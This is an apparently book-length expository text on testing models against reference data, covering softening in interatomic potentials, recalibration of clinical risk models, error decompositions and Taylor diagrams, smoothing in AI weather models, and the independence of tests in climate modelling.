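AI models of materials allow rescaling to be tested against a reference with almost no noise. These models, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. They learn from density functional theory, a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024), Deng, Choi and colleagues tested three such models (M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0) on arrangements unlike those in their training data.

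The training data came mostly from crystals close to equilibrium, where atoms are near their preferred positions and the forces on them are small. The tests used atoms at surfaces, around defects or moving between sites. All three models generally predicted energies and forces that were too low. Deng and colleagues call this softening because the predicted energy rises too gently as atoms move away from equilibrium, as if the springs between them were too weak.

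The models often had the pattern right. When a magnesium ion moves through a crystal, for example, its energy rises and falls along the path, and the highest rise is the barrier that determines how easily the ion moves. Deng and colleagues show one path for which all three models reproduced the shape of the energy curve but made the barrier too low. Over 470 such paths, most of the predicted barriers were too low, and the average error ranged from 0.30 electronvolts for MACE-MP-0 to 0.49 for M3GNet. A battery researcher could still use the models to look for promising materials, but would overestimate how easily ions move by relying on the predicted barriers.

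For 229 crystals, Deng and colleagues also divided the highest vibration frequency each model predicted by the highest frequency in the reference. This peak ratio was below 1 for more than 90% of the crystals. To measure softening away from equilibrium, they simulated 1,000 other compounds at about 730 °C, took ten arrangements of the atoms in each, and fitted a line for each compound to the predicted forces against the reference forces. With all three models, the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds.

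This slope comes from regressing the predictions on the reference, the reverse of the calibration slope, so a value below 1 means the predictions are too weak. Regressing in this direction is reasonable here because the reference forces come from a calculation with very little random error.

Deng and colleagues rescaled the predictions by multiplying the energy by a constant c. Force is the rate at which energy changes with position, so this also multiplies every force by c. They estimated c for CHGNet from a single arrangement of one lithium compound and tested it on 100 other arrangements of the same compound. The slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, which implies c was about 1.12. The average force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per ångström.

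A single example removed most of the systematic weakness, but the total error fell by only 13%. Even the multiplier that brings the slope to exactly 1 would have reduced the error only to 0.162, so most of the error wasn't uniform softening. Adjusting all of CHGNet's parameters can also change the pattern, and doing so with ten arrangements reduced the error to 0.125. Across the 1,000 compounds, Deng and colleagues estimate that one multiplier per compound would remove about 15% of the force error. They call this a considerable part of the error, which is fair for such a simple correction, but it is unlikely to make an inaccurate model accurate.

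The test rightly used separate arrangements for fitting and confirming, but all of them came from simulations of the same compound, so it doesn't show that a factor estimated for one compound works for another. The multiplier also strengthens forces near equilibrium, where the model may already have been accurate. Its effect varies by property. Multiplying the energy by 1.12 raises every barrier by 12%, but raises vibration frequencies by only about 6%, because frequencies depend on the square root of the stiffness.

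More varied training data would address the cause. Deng and colleagues note that GNoME, a Google DeepMind model trained on 89 million structures, showed less softening, though some remained.

### Risk predictions in a new hospital

Clinical risk models predict an outcome and not a response, but researchers who test them in new hospitals make the same distinction between pattern and magnitude. They call the pattern part discrimination, which is the ability to give higher risks to patients who go on to have the event, such as a heart attack, than to those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC:

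AUC = share of pairs, each with one patient who had the event and one who didn't, in which the first had the higher predicted risk

Tied pairs count as half. An AUC of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and random guessing would give 0.5. Like rank correlation, the AUC depends only on the order.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. The simplest check, called calibration-in-the-large, compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. The difference is the mean offset. Researchers also calculate a calibration slope, which they fit on the log-odds scale because an event either happens or doesn't. On this scale, a risk p becomes log[p/(1 − p)]. As with other responses, a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

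*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) uses two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke to show how much calibration can matter. On two million British patients, QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so they ranked patients almost equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. If doctors treated every man between 35 and 74 whose predicted risk was at least 20%, they would treat 110 men in every 1,000 using QRISK2 and 206 using NICE Framingham. Choosing the model with the slightly higher AUC would therefore nearly double the number of men treated.

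Models are often poorly calibrated in a new place because the disease is more or less common there than where researchers developed the model. Another cause is overfitting, in which the model learns random features of its training data and makes its predictions too extreme. The local disease rate alone doesn't reliably predict the direction of the error. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease and tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model overestimated the risks in Innsbruck, with a calibration slope of 0.63, even though the higher disease rate there would lead one to expect underestimates.

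Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to local data. The simplest version has two constants, a and b:

log[new risk/(1 − new risk)] = a + b × log[old risk/(1 − old risk)]

If b is positive, the patients stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. Using log-odds also keeps every risk between 0 and 100%, which a plain multiplier wouldn't.

Sometimes a model's predictions need only a shift. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) tested a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 patients from outside the development group. The AUC was 0.718, compared with 0.708 in the original patients, and the calibration slope was close to 1, at 1.13. But the predicted risks were too high by 1.04 on the log-odds scale, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 26%. Only 25 patients had the event, so all of these numbers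 are uncertain.

Other models' predictions also need to be spread further apart. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026), models that predicted death in intensive care ranked patients well on every database, but their calibration slopes were between 2.78 and 3.53, so the predicted risks were far too similar to each other. The same study's models of when patients would leave intensive care were close to calibrated but ranked patients less well.

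Recalibration can decide whether a model is worth using. *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* (2026) tested predictions of death within a year on 8,456 hospital admissions. About 1.8 times as many deaths occurred as predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.29. The researchers estimated a correction on some patients and checked it on others. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). Recalibration lowered it from 0.277 to 0.227 and hardly changed discrimination. Deaths followed about 45% of the admissions, so predicting 45% for everyone would have scored about 0.247. Before recalibration, the model scored worse than that, even though it ranked patients better than chance.

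In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) describe a case where one correction for the whole hospital fails. They trained a model on patients from two Dutch hospitals to predict whether someone leaving intensive care would return or die within seven days, then tested it without recalibration at a third hospital, in Amsterdam. The AUC was 0.729 on patients from the original two hospitals and 0.711 at the new one. The average predicted risk at the new hospital was 8.1%, but only 5.9% of patients returned or died.

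Multiplying every predicted risk by 0.73 would correct the average but make the predictions worse for about half of the patients, as the following table shows.

| Patients in the new hospital | Predicted risk | Risk × 0.73 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.1% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Cardiac surgery | 6.8% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Others | 9.3% | 6.8% | 9.2% |

The original predictions were almost exactly right for patients who hadn't had heart surgery, and the multiplier would make them about a quarter too low. For patients who had, the predicted risks would still be more than twice the observed rate. Dam and colleagues suggest that differences in surgical technique and local discharge rules may explain why the model failed on the heart surgery patients.

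An error in magnitude that affects only one group also becomes an error in ranking when the groups are pooled. A model that Dam and colleagues trained at the Amsterdam hospital had an AUC of 0.765 there, 0.054 higher than the imported model. Within each of the two patient groups, however, the imported model's AUC was at most 0.016 lower. It ranked patients well within each group but placed too many cardiac patients above non-cardiac patients who were at greater risk. A separate correction for cardiac patients should therefore improve both the ranking and the predicted risks. The hospital would have limited data for this, since its nearly 19 years of records contain only about 160 events among cardiac patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event for a precise calibration curve, though estimating a single shift requires fewer.

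The same problem affects the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 542,848 adults in California. The C index in the table is a version of the AUC for patients followed for different lengths of time. The full version adds blood sugar, a urine test and neighbourhood deprivation to the basic version.

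| Group | C index, basic version | Predicted / observed risk, basic version | Predicted / observed risk, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.764 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Asian, all groups | 0.773 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 0.806 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Korean | 0.748 | 1.39 | 1.07 |

The basic equations ranked people about equally well in most groups, but they underestimated the risk for White adults and overestimated it for Asian adults. Multiplying everyone's prediction by the same number would therefore reduce the error for one group and increase it for the other. The full version lowered the predictions for everyone, which nearly removed the error for Asian adults and made it much worse for White adults. Many patients had no record of the two laboratory tests, and Au and colleagues think this may partly explain the difference.

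Separate corrections for each group may still fail if the reason for the error changes over time or from place to place. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (2026) argues that the PREVENT equations have this problem. They account for the chance that someone dies of another cause before developing heart disease, but they group cancer, overdose, suicide and all other such causes together. The mix of causes differs between populations, and the paper proposes that the equations therefore underestimate cardiovascular risk where overdoses, suicides and injuries are unusually common. If that explanation is right, standard recalibration cannot correct the mismatch, and the equations would have to treat the causes of death separately.

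## How squared error mixes pattern and magnitude

In the invented example of five regions, Models A and B have the same root-mean-square error, although Model A predicts changes that are too small and Model B predicts changes in the wrong places. Splitting the mean squared error (the same score before taking the square root) into parts shows how such different failures can produce the same number.

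### Splitting the error into parts

Each miss is the sum of two pieces:

pᵢ − rᵢ = (p̄ − r̄) + [(pᵢ − p̄) − (rᵢ − r̄)]

The first piece is the mean offset, which is the same for every item. The second is the miss that remains after subtracting both averages. Squaring the sum also produces a product of the two pieces, but this disappears in the average over all items because the second piece averages to zero. The result is

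mean squared error = (mean offset)² + centred error

where the centred error is the average square of the second piece. Multiplying out that square gives

centred error = variance of prediction + variance of reference − 2 × covariance

The covariance is the centred correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Let a be the amplitude ratio and r, without a subscript, the centred correlation. Dividing by the variance of the reference then gives

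centred error / variance of reference = a² + 1 − 2ar = (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − r)

The term (1 − a)² is zero if the predicted differences between items have the right size, and 2a(1 − r) is zero if the pattern is perfect. In *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) used this version to study models of river flow, building on a related formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1988. The following table shows the results for the four invented models, in squared degrees.

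| Model | Squared mean offset | Amplitude part | Pattern part | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| D | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Model A's error comes entirely from magnitude and Model B's entirely from pattern. But the pattern term, 2a(1 − r), also depends on the amplitude ratio a, so a model can reduce it either by predicting the pattern more accurately or by predicting weaker differences.

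### The Taylor diagram

Taylor (2001), in *Summarizing multiple aspects of model performance in a single diagram*, noticed that the formula for the centred error has the same form as the law of cosines, with the correlation in place of the cosine. If two sides of a triangle have lengths a and 1 and meet at an angle φ, the square of the third side is a² + 1 − 2a cos φ.

To draw the diagram, evaluators put the reference on the horizontal axis, at a distance of 1 from the origin, and each prediction at a distance a from the origin, at an angle whose cosine is r. The distance between a prediction and the reference is the square root of the centred error, in units of the reference's standard deviation. Model A lies on the horizontal axis, halfway to the reference. Model B is as far from the origin as the reference, but at an angle of about 104° from the horizontal axis.

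Taylor plotted how 28 atmosphere models simulated the yearly cycle of rain over India. Three had similarly good timing, but one of these made the cycle much too weak and another made it far too strong. A fourth model had about the right strength, but its monsoon came too early. Two observational records of the rain had a correlation of 0.997, but the cycle was substantially weaker in one than in the other, so the observations constrained the cycle's pattern much better than its strength.

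The diagram leaves out the mean offset, so Model D would sit exactly on the reference point despite being 1 °C too warm everywhere. Taylor solves this by drawing a line from the model's point, as long as the offset and at a right angle to the line between the model's point and the reference point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from the reference point to the far end of the added line is the full root-mean-square error.

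### Why damping lowers the error

Suppose a model has reached the limit of what it can predict, so that r is fixed, but its developers can still adjust a. The centred error can also be written as

a² + 1 − 2ar = (a − r)² + 1 − r²

Only the first term depends on a, and it is zero when a = r. Unless the pattern is perfect, squared error is therefore lowest when the prediction is damped. On a Taylor diagram, all predictions with the same positive correlation lie on a straight line from the origin, and the point on that line closest to the reference is a distance r from the origin.

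| Correlation | Error at the right size (a = 1) | Error with the best damping (a = r) | Error for no change (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With a correlation of 0.6, damping the predicted differences by 40% lowers the error from 0.80 to 0.64. With a correlation below 0.5, a prediction of the right size scores worse than a forecast of no change, even though it contains some correct information about the pattern. (The last column applies to any forecast that is the same everywhere, because the centred error ignores averages. In the full score, a forecast of no change is also charged for missing the average change.)

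A model can also have a larger squared error than another model even when both its correlation and its amplitude are better. A model with a correlation of 0.65 and exactly the right amplitude has an error of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the damped model with a correlation of 0.6.

Gupta and colleagues found such cases in practice. They took a simple model that calculates river flow from rainfall and fitted it separately to 49 Austrian river basins, using five years of daily data. For each basin, they chose the settings that maximized the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observations. The resulting amplitude ratio was close to the correlation, as the formula predicts, and was within 10% of the correct value in only 18% of basins. The calculated flows also tended to vary too little in the next three years, which they had set aside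 for testing.

They then repeated the fit with a score that is best when the amplitude is correct. All 49 amplitude ratios were now within 10% of 1 over the five years used for fitting, and the correlations hardly changed. For the Zaya River, the correlation rose from 0.714 to 0.733, the amplitude ratio moved from 0.871 to 1.026, and the average flow also became more accurate, but the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency fell from 0.484 to 0.452.

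### Telling damping from a weak response

An amplitude ratio below 1 can therefore mean that the model responds too weakly, or that it is uncertain and its predictions are damped accordingly. To tell which, multiply the predicted differences from the average by a constant k. The amplitude ratio becomes ka and the correlation stays the same, so the error is lowest when ka = r, or

k = r/a

This is the calibration slope. For Model C it is 0.47, whereas the multiplier in the previous section was 0.84 because it also scaled the average response. The table below shows three predictions with the same amplitude ratio of 0.6.

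| Correlation | Best multiplier (r/a) | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.58 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The first prediction is a true under-response because it is too weak even after allowing for its uncertainty. Strengthening it by 58% more than halves the error, but whether the same factor works elsewhere depends on the conditions for rescaling. The second is damped exactly as much as its uncertainty warrants, so any multiplier other than 1 would make it worse. The third looks equally damped but is still too strong given how little it gets right.

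A calibration slope of 1 means that the average outcome matches the prediction, which is what someone who acts on every forecast needs. Someone who builds flood defences instead needs to know how much of a real flood the model would have predicted. The reverse slope, of the prediction against the reference, measures this and equals r × a. Gupta and colleagues found a calibration slope of 0.96 but a reverse slope of only 0.77 for the Pitten, a river in Austria. The forecasts were almost unbiased on average but tended to be too low when the river was high.

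A slope of 1 also doesn't prove that the uncertainty was unavoidable, since another model might reach a higher correlation. The slope can change under new conditions, too. For example, a model may learn to damp its predictions to 0.6 times the observed magnitude where its correlation is 0.6. If the correlation then falls to 0.3, its predictions will be twice as strong as they should be.

### Smooth forecasts from AI weather models

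Training on squared error pushes an AI model towards the same compromise. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of five towns, each equally likely. If a forecast puts all 10 mm in one town, its squared errors add up to 0 when it is right and 200 when it is wrong, which averages 160. A forecast of no rain has a total of 100. A forecast of 2 mm in every town has the lowest total, 80. This forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, but it cannot be correct because the rain will fall on only one town.

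In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) examined this effect in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind AI weather model that produces a single forecast for each starting state. They split each weather map into waves of different lengths, much as a sound can be split into pitches. The squared error of the whole map is the sum of the squared errors at each wavelength, and each wavelength has its own amplitude ratio and correlation. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, so their correlations are lower and the model minimizes error by smoothing them more. Correlations also fall at longer forecast times, so smoothing should increase with time.

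Subich and colleagues saw both effects when they tracked a coarser version of GraphCast during training. For features about 400 km across, the amplitude ratio stayed close to the correlation. The model quickly learned to smooth these features, then partly sharpened them again as it got better at predicting them. Training on forecasts of up to three days made the forecasts for the later days smoother.

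Smoothing of this kind doesn't by itself explain a weak response to a new climate. Subel and Zanna trained ocean models on squared error, and the models' low amplitude ratios look like damping. But training scored the models on individual months, while a climate response is a difference between averages over many years. Unpredictable variations largely cancel in those averages, so a model could smooth them heavily and still get the response right.

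### Changing the training loss

A training loss is the score that a model's training tries to minimize. Subich and colleagues wanted one that lowers the error from a wrong pattern only if the pattern improves. At each wavelength, in units of the reference variance, they replaced

(1 − a)² + 2a(1 − r)

with

(1 − a)² + 2 × max(a², 1) × (1 − r)

where max(a², 1) is the larger of the two numbers. As long as a is below 1, the second term no longer shrinks when the prediction gets weaker. With a correlation of 0.6, the damped prediction now scores 0.96 and the one with the right amplitude scores 0.80, which reverses their order. If a is above 1, the second term grows with it, so exaggerating doesn't help either.

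Subich and colleagues continued training the published version of GraphCast with the new loss, using weather from 2016 to 2021. They began with single six-hour steps and gradually extended the forecasts to three days. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year for training models of similar size from scratch. They then compared the original and modified models on weather from 2022.

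In the original model's five-day forecasts, waves shorter than about 1,250 km had lost more than a quarter of their energy. The modified model had no such loss at small scales, and Subich and colleagues put its effective resolution at 160 km. The improvement is real, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because 160 km is the wavelength below which the modified model produces too much variation instead of too little.

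Tropical cyclones are a clearer test because they have both a position and a strength. The original model made storms too weak, and the error grew with lead time. The modified model's storms were about as strong as those in the weather analyses used as its reference, which are slightly weak compared with direct observations. Its position errors were equivalent to the original's, so correcting the strength of the storms did not make their locations less accurate. Five days ahead, both models placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its actual position, but the original predicted an unrealistically weak storm.

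It can reduce accuracy in other cases. A version that Subich and colleagues trained only on single six-hour steps was also sharp, but its longer forecasts correlated less well with the real weather at all scales. They also caution that they haven't shown that the forecasts are better out of distribution, for example in a future climate. One reason for doubt is that the model learns from the new loss how strong weather features are in the training climate, but not how much their strength should change in a warmer one.

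### Forecasts with a range of outcomes

Probabilistic models avoid the compromise by producing many different forecasts, called an ensemble, from the same starting state. Each member can have a full-strength storm in a different place, and the differences between members show how uncertain the forecast is.

AIFS-CRPS, a model from the European weather centre ECMWF, learns to do this with a loss called the continuous ranked probability score:

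CRPS = average distance between members and outcome − ½ × average distance between members

A lower score is better. Suppose a town will get either 0 or 10 mm of rain, with equal probability. If every member predicts 5 mm, the score is 5. If half the members predict 0 and half predict 10, the average distance to the outcome is still 5, but the second term subtracts 2.5, so the score is 2.5. Google DeepMind's GenCast uses squared error only to learn how to remove artificial noise from weather maps. It then starts each forecast from different random noise, so each forecast produces a different map.

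Evaluators have to decide whether to score an ensemble's average or its individual members. If 36% of the variance is predictable, each member of an ideal ensemble has an amplitude ratio of 1 but a correlation of only 0.36 with the real outcome, giving a squared error of 1.28. For the average of very many members, the amplitude ratio and correlation are both 0.6, giving a squared error of 0.64. The average is the better single estimate, but individual members show more accurately how strong real storms get. Comparing one model's average with another model's individual members would therefore be unfair.

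Subich and colleagues regard sharp forecasts and a good ensemble as separate problems. They cite an ensemble of 29 separately trained models that produced a realistic range of outcomes even though every member was too smooth. An ensemble with a realistic range in familiar weather can also still respond too weakly to a new condition. If every member responds at half the correct strength, the ensemble average will also be half as strong as it should be.

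### Putting the parts back into one number

The score that Gupta and colleagues used for their second fit is now known as the Kling–Gupta efficiency. It combines the correlation, the amplitude ratio and the ratio of the averages, b = p̄/r̄:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)²]

A perfect prediction scores 1. Damping no longer improves the score, but a reader again can't tell from it what is wrong with a model. A score of 0.8 can result from a correlation of 0.8 with everything else perfect, differences that are 20% too small, or an average that is 20% too high. Among the invented models, A scores 0.29, C 0.21, D 0.17, and B, the one the electricity company needs, scores lowest at −0.25.

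A simulation with two errors can also score better than a simulation with only one of them. *When best is the enemy of good* (Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2023) uses a constructed river record with two floods. One simulation made the first flood 25% too small and reproduced the second perfectly. The other made the same error on the first flood and also made the second 20% too large. The second simulation is worse, but its errors partly cancel in the average flow and in the amplitude ratio. Its score, calculated from the components reported in the paper, is about 0.95, against 0.84 for the better simulation. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency ranked the two correctly because squared errors can't cancel.

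A model can have a negative Kling–Gupta efficiency and still beat a baseline that always predicts the observed average, although many hydrologists have treated a negative score as a sign of a bad model. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) showed in *Inherent benchmark or not?* that this baseline scores 1 − √2, or about −0.41, if one counts its undefined correlation as zero, so a model that scores −0.2 does better.

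The ratio of the averages, b, is also a problem for responses because, unlike river flow, which is always positive, a response may contain increases and decreases that nearly cancel. If the real average change is 0.01 °C and the predicted one is 0.05 °C, b is 5 and the score is at most −3, although the predicted average is off by only 0.04 °C. A later variant of the score removes this problem by replacing the ratio term with the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the reference.

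Any composite score also depends on how its designer weights the parts. Taylor proposed two scores that both improve when the correlation rises or the amplitude gets closer to the truth, but the second gives more weight to correlation. When two models of Indian rainfall were compared, the one with the poorer correlation scored higher than the other on the first score and lower on the second. Taylor concluded that no single score could suit everyone, because how much each part matters depends on the application.

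Practitioners still have good reasons to want a single number. Training an AI model requires one quantity to optimize, as does software that searches through thousands of parameter settings. Someone choosing between dozens of models also has to rank them. Gupta and colleagues accepted this but recommended reporting the correlation, the offset and the variability as well. They presented their own score mainly to illustrate the problems with squared error, not to replace it.

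Knoben and colleagues suggest choosing the weights and the baseline to suit the purpose. In one of their examples, they added 0.7 mm a day to a river's observed flow, which nearly doubled the average but barely altered the flood peaks. The resulting simulation had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.96 and a Kling–Gupta efficiency of 0.03. It could be used to forecast floods, but not to calculate how much water a reservoir will receive.

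## Which test data are independent, and of what

Even a well-chosen score is misleading if the test data are not independent. There are four separate ways in which a test can lack independence:

- The model may have learned from the test data during training.
- Its developers may have used the test data to tune the model, or to choose it over other models.
- The reference data may come from a process that shares the model's errors.
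- The test cases may resemble each other so closely that hundreds of them contain little more information than a few.

Passing one of these checks doesn't mean passing the others. For example, a simulated climate may not be in an emulator's training data, but if the simulation the emulator imitates also produced the reference data, the emulator and the reference data can contain the same errors.

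### Future scenarios in the training data

Climate modellers simulate the coming century under several emissions scenarios. Suppose researchers train an emulator on scenarios with 2 °C and 4 °C of warming, then test it on one with 3 °C. The test scenario is out-of-sample but within the range of the training data, so an emulator that averaged the two training scenarios would do well.

Navarro, Wolf and colleagues call this problem data contamination in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026). They point out that many emulators learn from simulations that already include future scenarios. Testing such an emulator on scenarios from the same pool is effectively in-distribution, even if researchers describe it as out-of-distribution.

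To avoid this, Navarro and colleagues trained three AI models only on simulations of 1850 to 2014. They tested the models on simulations up to 2100, under one scenario with low emissions and one with very high emissions. The most accurate was ClimaX, a large model already trained on a broad collection of climate simulations. But its rainfall error was up to 8.44% higher in the new scenarios than in a test on the historical period, while the errors of the two simpler models changed less.

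The design is better than most, but Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that some contamination remains. ClimaX had earlier been trained on historical runs of the climate models that also produced the test data. The historical test was probably also too easy, because it used a random tenth of the samples from 1850 to 2014. Many of those test samples would have had near neighbours in the training set.

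All three models were also inaccurate in every test, with errors between 0.8 and 1.1, while the best emulators typically achieve 0.2 to 0.3. This makes the percentages hard to interpret. An increase of 8.44% on an error of 1.0 is about 0.08, but for an emulator with an error of 0.25, adding 0.08 would increase the error by about a third. The study used root-mean-square error, which doesn't show whether the pattern or the amount of rainfall got worse.

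### Tuning and selection

Physics-based climate models don't learn from data the way AI models do, but they have adjustable parameters for processes too small to simulate directly, such as cloud formation. According to Braconnot and colleagues, modellers developed and calibrated the models of the time using observations from the previous 40 years. Agreement with those observations is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict a different climate.

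Schmidt, Annan and colleagues (2014), in *Using palaeo-climate comparisons to constrain future projections in CMIP5*, note that models that simulate the modern climate well often give the same range of future projections as models that simulate it badly. The reasons they suggest include tuning and the small size of recent changes compared with those projected for the future.

Choosing between models has a similar effect to tuning. Suppose 20 models are equally good, but luck moves each one's test score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best score will on average be about 0.19 above the models' true level, and the winner will lose this advantage on fresh data. The same happens when developers save many versions of one model and keep the version with the best test score.

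Schmidt and colleagues call simulations of past climates true out-of-sample tests because modellers hadn't used those climates for tuning. They don't think tuning a model to a past climate is necessarily unwise, but it would complicate some of the comparisons. A past climate also isn't necessarily a new condition for an emulator, since its temperatures may all lie within the range of the emulator's training data.

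### Climate models and two past climates

In the Palaeoclimate Modelling Intercomparison Project (PMIP), modelling groups around the world simulate the same past climates. Two of these climates have received the most attention.

At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered northern North America and Scandinavia, and sea level was about 120 m lower than today. The air contained about 185 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 284 before industrialization. In the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, the main difference from pre-industrial conditions was the Earth's orbit, which brought more summer sunlight to the Northern Hemisphere. The increase was about 25 watts per square metre between 40° and 50° north, but the yearly average hardly changed.

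Nobody measured these climates with instruments, so researchers reconstruct them from proxies. These are natural records that depend on the climate, such as pollen, the remains of marine microorganisms and the chemistry of ice cores. The table below compares the reconstructions with the simulations.

| Past climate | Change in the reconstructions | Direction in the models | Size in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
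| Last Glacial Maximum | More cooling over land than over sea | Right | Realistic in most models |
| Last Glacial Maximum | More cooling near the poles than in the tropics | Right | Too weak in Antarctica |
| Last Glacial Maximum | Cooling of the North Atlantic and Eurasia | Right | Too weak by at least 3–5 °C |
| Mid-Holocene | Stronger African summer monsoon | Right | Rain 20–50% too low |
| Mid-Holocene | Wetter and cooler central Eurasia | Wrong | – |

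The first four rows summarize the findings of Braconnot and colleagues. The last row comes from *Evaluation of CMIP5 palaeo-simulations to improve climate projections* (2015), in which Harrison, Bartlein and colleagues reviewed tests of the next generation of models. They concluded that models generally shift regional climates in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. A model's performance on past climates was only weakly related to its errors in the present climate, so accuracy in simulating the present climate was again a poor guide to accuracy in simulating how climate changes.

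In central Eurasia, the models make the mid-Holocene summer drier and warmer than today's, the opposite of what happened. Bartlein, Harrison and Izumi (2017), in *Underlying causes of Eurasian midcontinental aridity in simulations of mid-Holocene climate*, traced the errors in both rainfall and temperature to an error in the simulated circulation. Temperature differences in the simulations become smaller, which weakens the westerly winds that bring moisture to the region. With less water to evaporate, more of the sun's energy heats the ground and the air.

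The table puts the African error at 20–50%, but according to a University of Reading news item about the 2015 review, models underestimate the change in northern African rainfall by at least 50%. These estimates may be compatible if the table's range refers to total rainfall. Suppose yearly rainfall rose from 400 to 800 mm, and a model with the right starting value predicted 560 mm. Its final rainfall would be 30% too low, but its predicted increase would be 60% too small.

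The models sometimes respond too strongly as well. *Climate model benchmarking with glacial and mid-Holocene climates* (2014) found that they consistently cooled the land too little at the Last Glacial Maximum but cooled the sea surface too much, especially in the tropics, so no single multiplier could correct both errors.

### Skill and the number of separate cases

Hargreaves, Annan and colleagues (2013), in *Skill and reliability of climate model ensembles at the Last Glacial Maximum and mid-Holocene*, scored the simulations against two baselines. One predicts no change, and the other predicts the same change everywhere, equal to the average change in the reconstructions. In the notation of the earlier formulas, with bᵢ for the baseline's prediction and eᵢ for the standard error of the reconstruction at place i, their score is

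skill = 1 − √{[Σ(pᵢ − rᵢ)² − Σeᵢ²] / [Σ(bᵢ − rᵢ)² − Σeᵢ²]}

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Subtracting Σeᵢ² accounts for errors in the proxies, much like the earlier noise correction for the amplitude ratio.

At the Last Glacial Maximum, the models did better than an assumption of no change, but this is an easy test because any response between zero and twice the right size passes it. None did much better than an assumption of uniform cooling, and more than half did worse when Hargreaves and colleagues scored land and sea separately. Scoring land and sea together gave much better results, mainly because the models correctly made the land cool more than the sea, so much of the agreement in pattern came from that one contrast.

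For the mid-Holocene, most models had negative skill on most of the measures, and none scored above 0.1. Their maps of temperature change in the hottest month typically had a slightly negative correlation with the reconstructions and varied far too little from place to place. James Annan (2015), a co-author of both studies, described on his blog a similar result from the Harrison review, with correlations close to zero for the mid-Holocene. A model can get a few broad features right, such as the strengthening of the African monsoon, and still fail to predict the changes at individual places.

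The comparison for the Last Glacial Maximum used 404 places. Hargreaves and colleagues, using the method of Bretherton and colleagues, estimated that these were equivalent to only about 8 independent places. This raises the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level from about 0.10 to about 0.71, and the individual models' correlations were between about 0.4 and 0.7. The true number of independent places is probably higher than 8, because an estimate from only 11 simulations can't exceed 11, but it is surely far below 404.

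Models can be near-duplicates too. The PMIP archive contained two versions of a Japanese model, MIROC, that differed by one minor bug fix. Hargreaves and colleagues kept only one, because counting both would have given the same evidence double weight. Giving less weight to other related models didn't change their results for the Last Glacial Maximum.

Two later studies tested CMIP6 models. *Large-scale features and evaluation of the PMIP4-CMIP6 midHolocene simulations* (Brierley, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) examined 16 models. The African monsoon covered 20–50% more area than in the control simulations, but its average rain rate rose by only about 10%, and the expansion was still weaker than in the reconstructions. Central Eurasia still became drier instead of wetter.

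Kageyama, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *The PMIP4 Last Glacial Maximum experiments*, found that newer models again reproduced the large-scale contrasts but underestimated changes in rainfall and the cooling outside the tropics, particularly in winter. These errors have persisted through several rounds of model development, so modellers evidently haven't tuned them away, and the past climates remain useful as tests.

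These repeated failures are not independent confirmations, because successive generations of models share much of their design and some models are updates of earlier ones. Brierley and colleagues compared the CMIP6 models with the previous generation at every point on the map and found no more significant differences than chance would produce. All three generations may get central Eurasia wrong because of the same mistake.

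### Reconstructions made with climate models

Proxies exist only at scattered sites, but researchers can fill the gaps by combining them with simulations. Kageyama and colleagues used several such reconstructions, including one for the land that combined pollen data with a starting estimate from the previous generation of PMIP simulations. Testing PMIP models against that reconstruction therefore partly compares them with earlier PMIP models.

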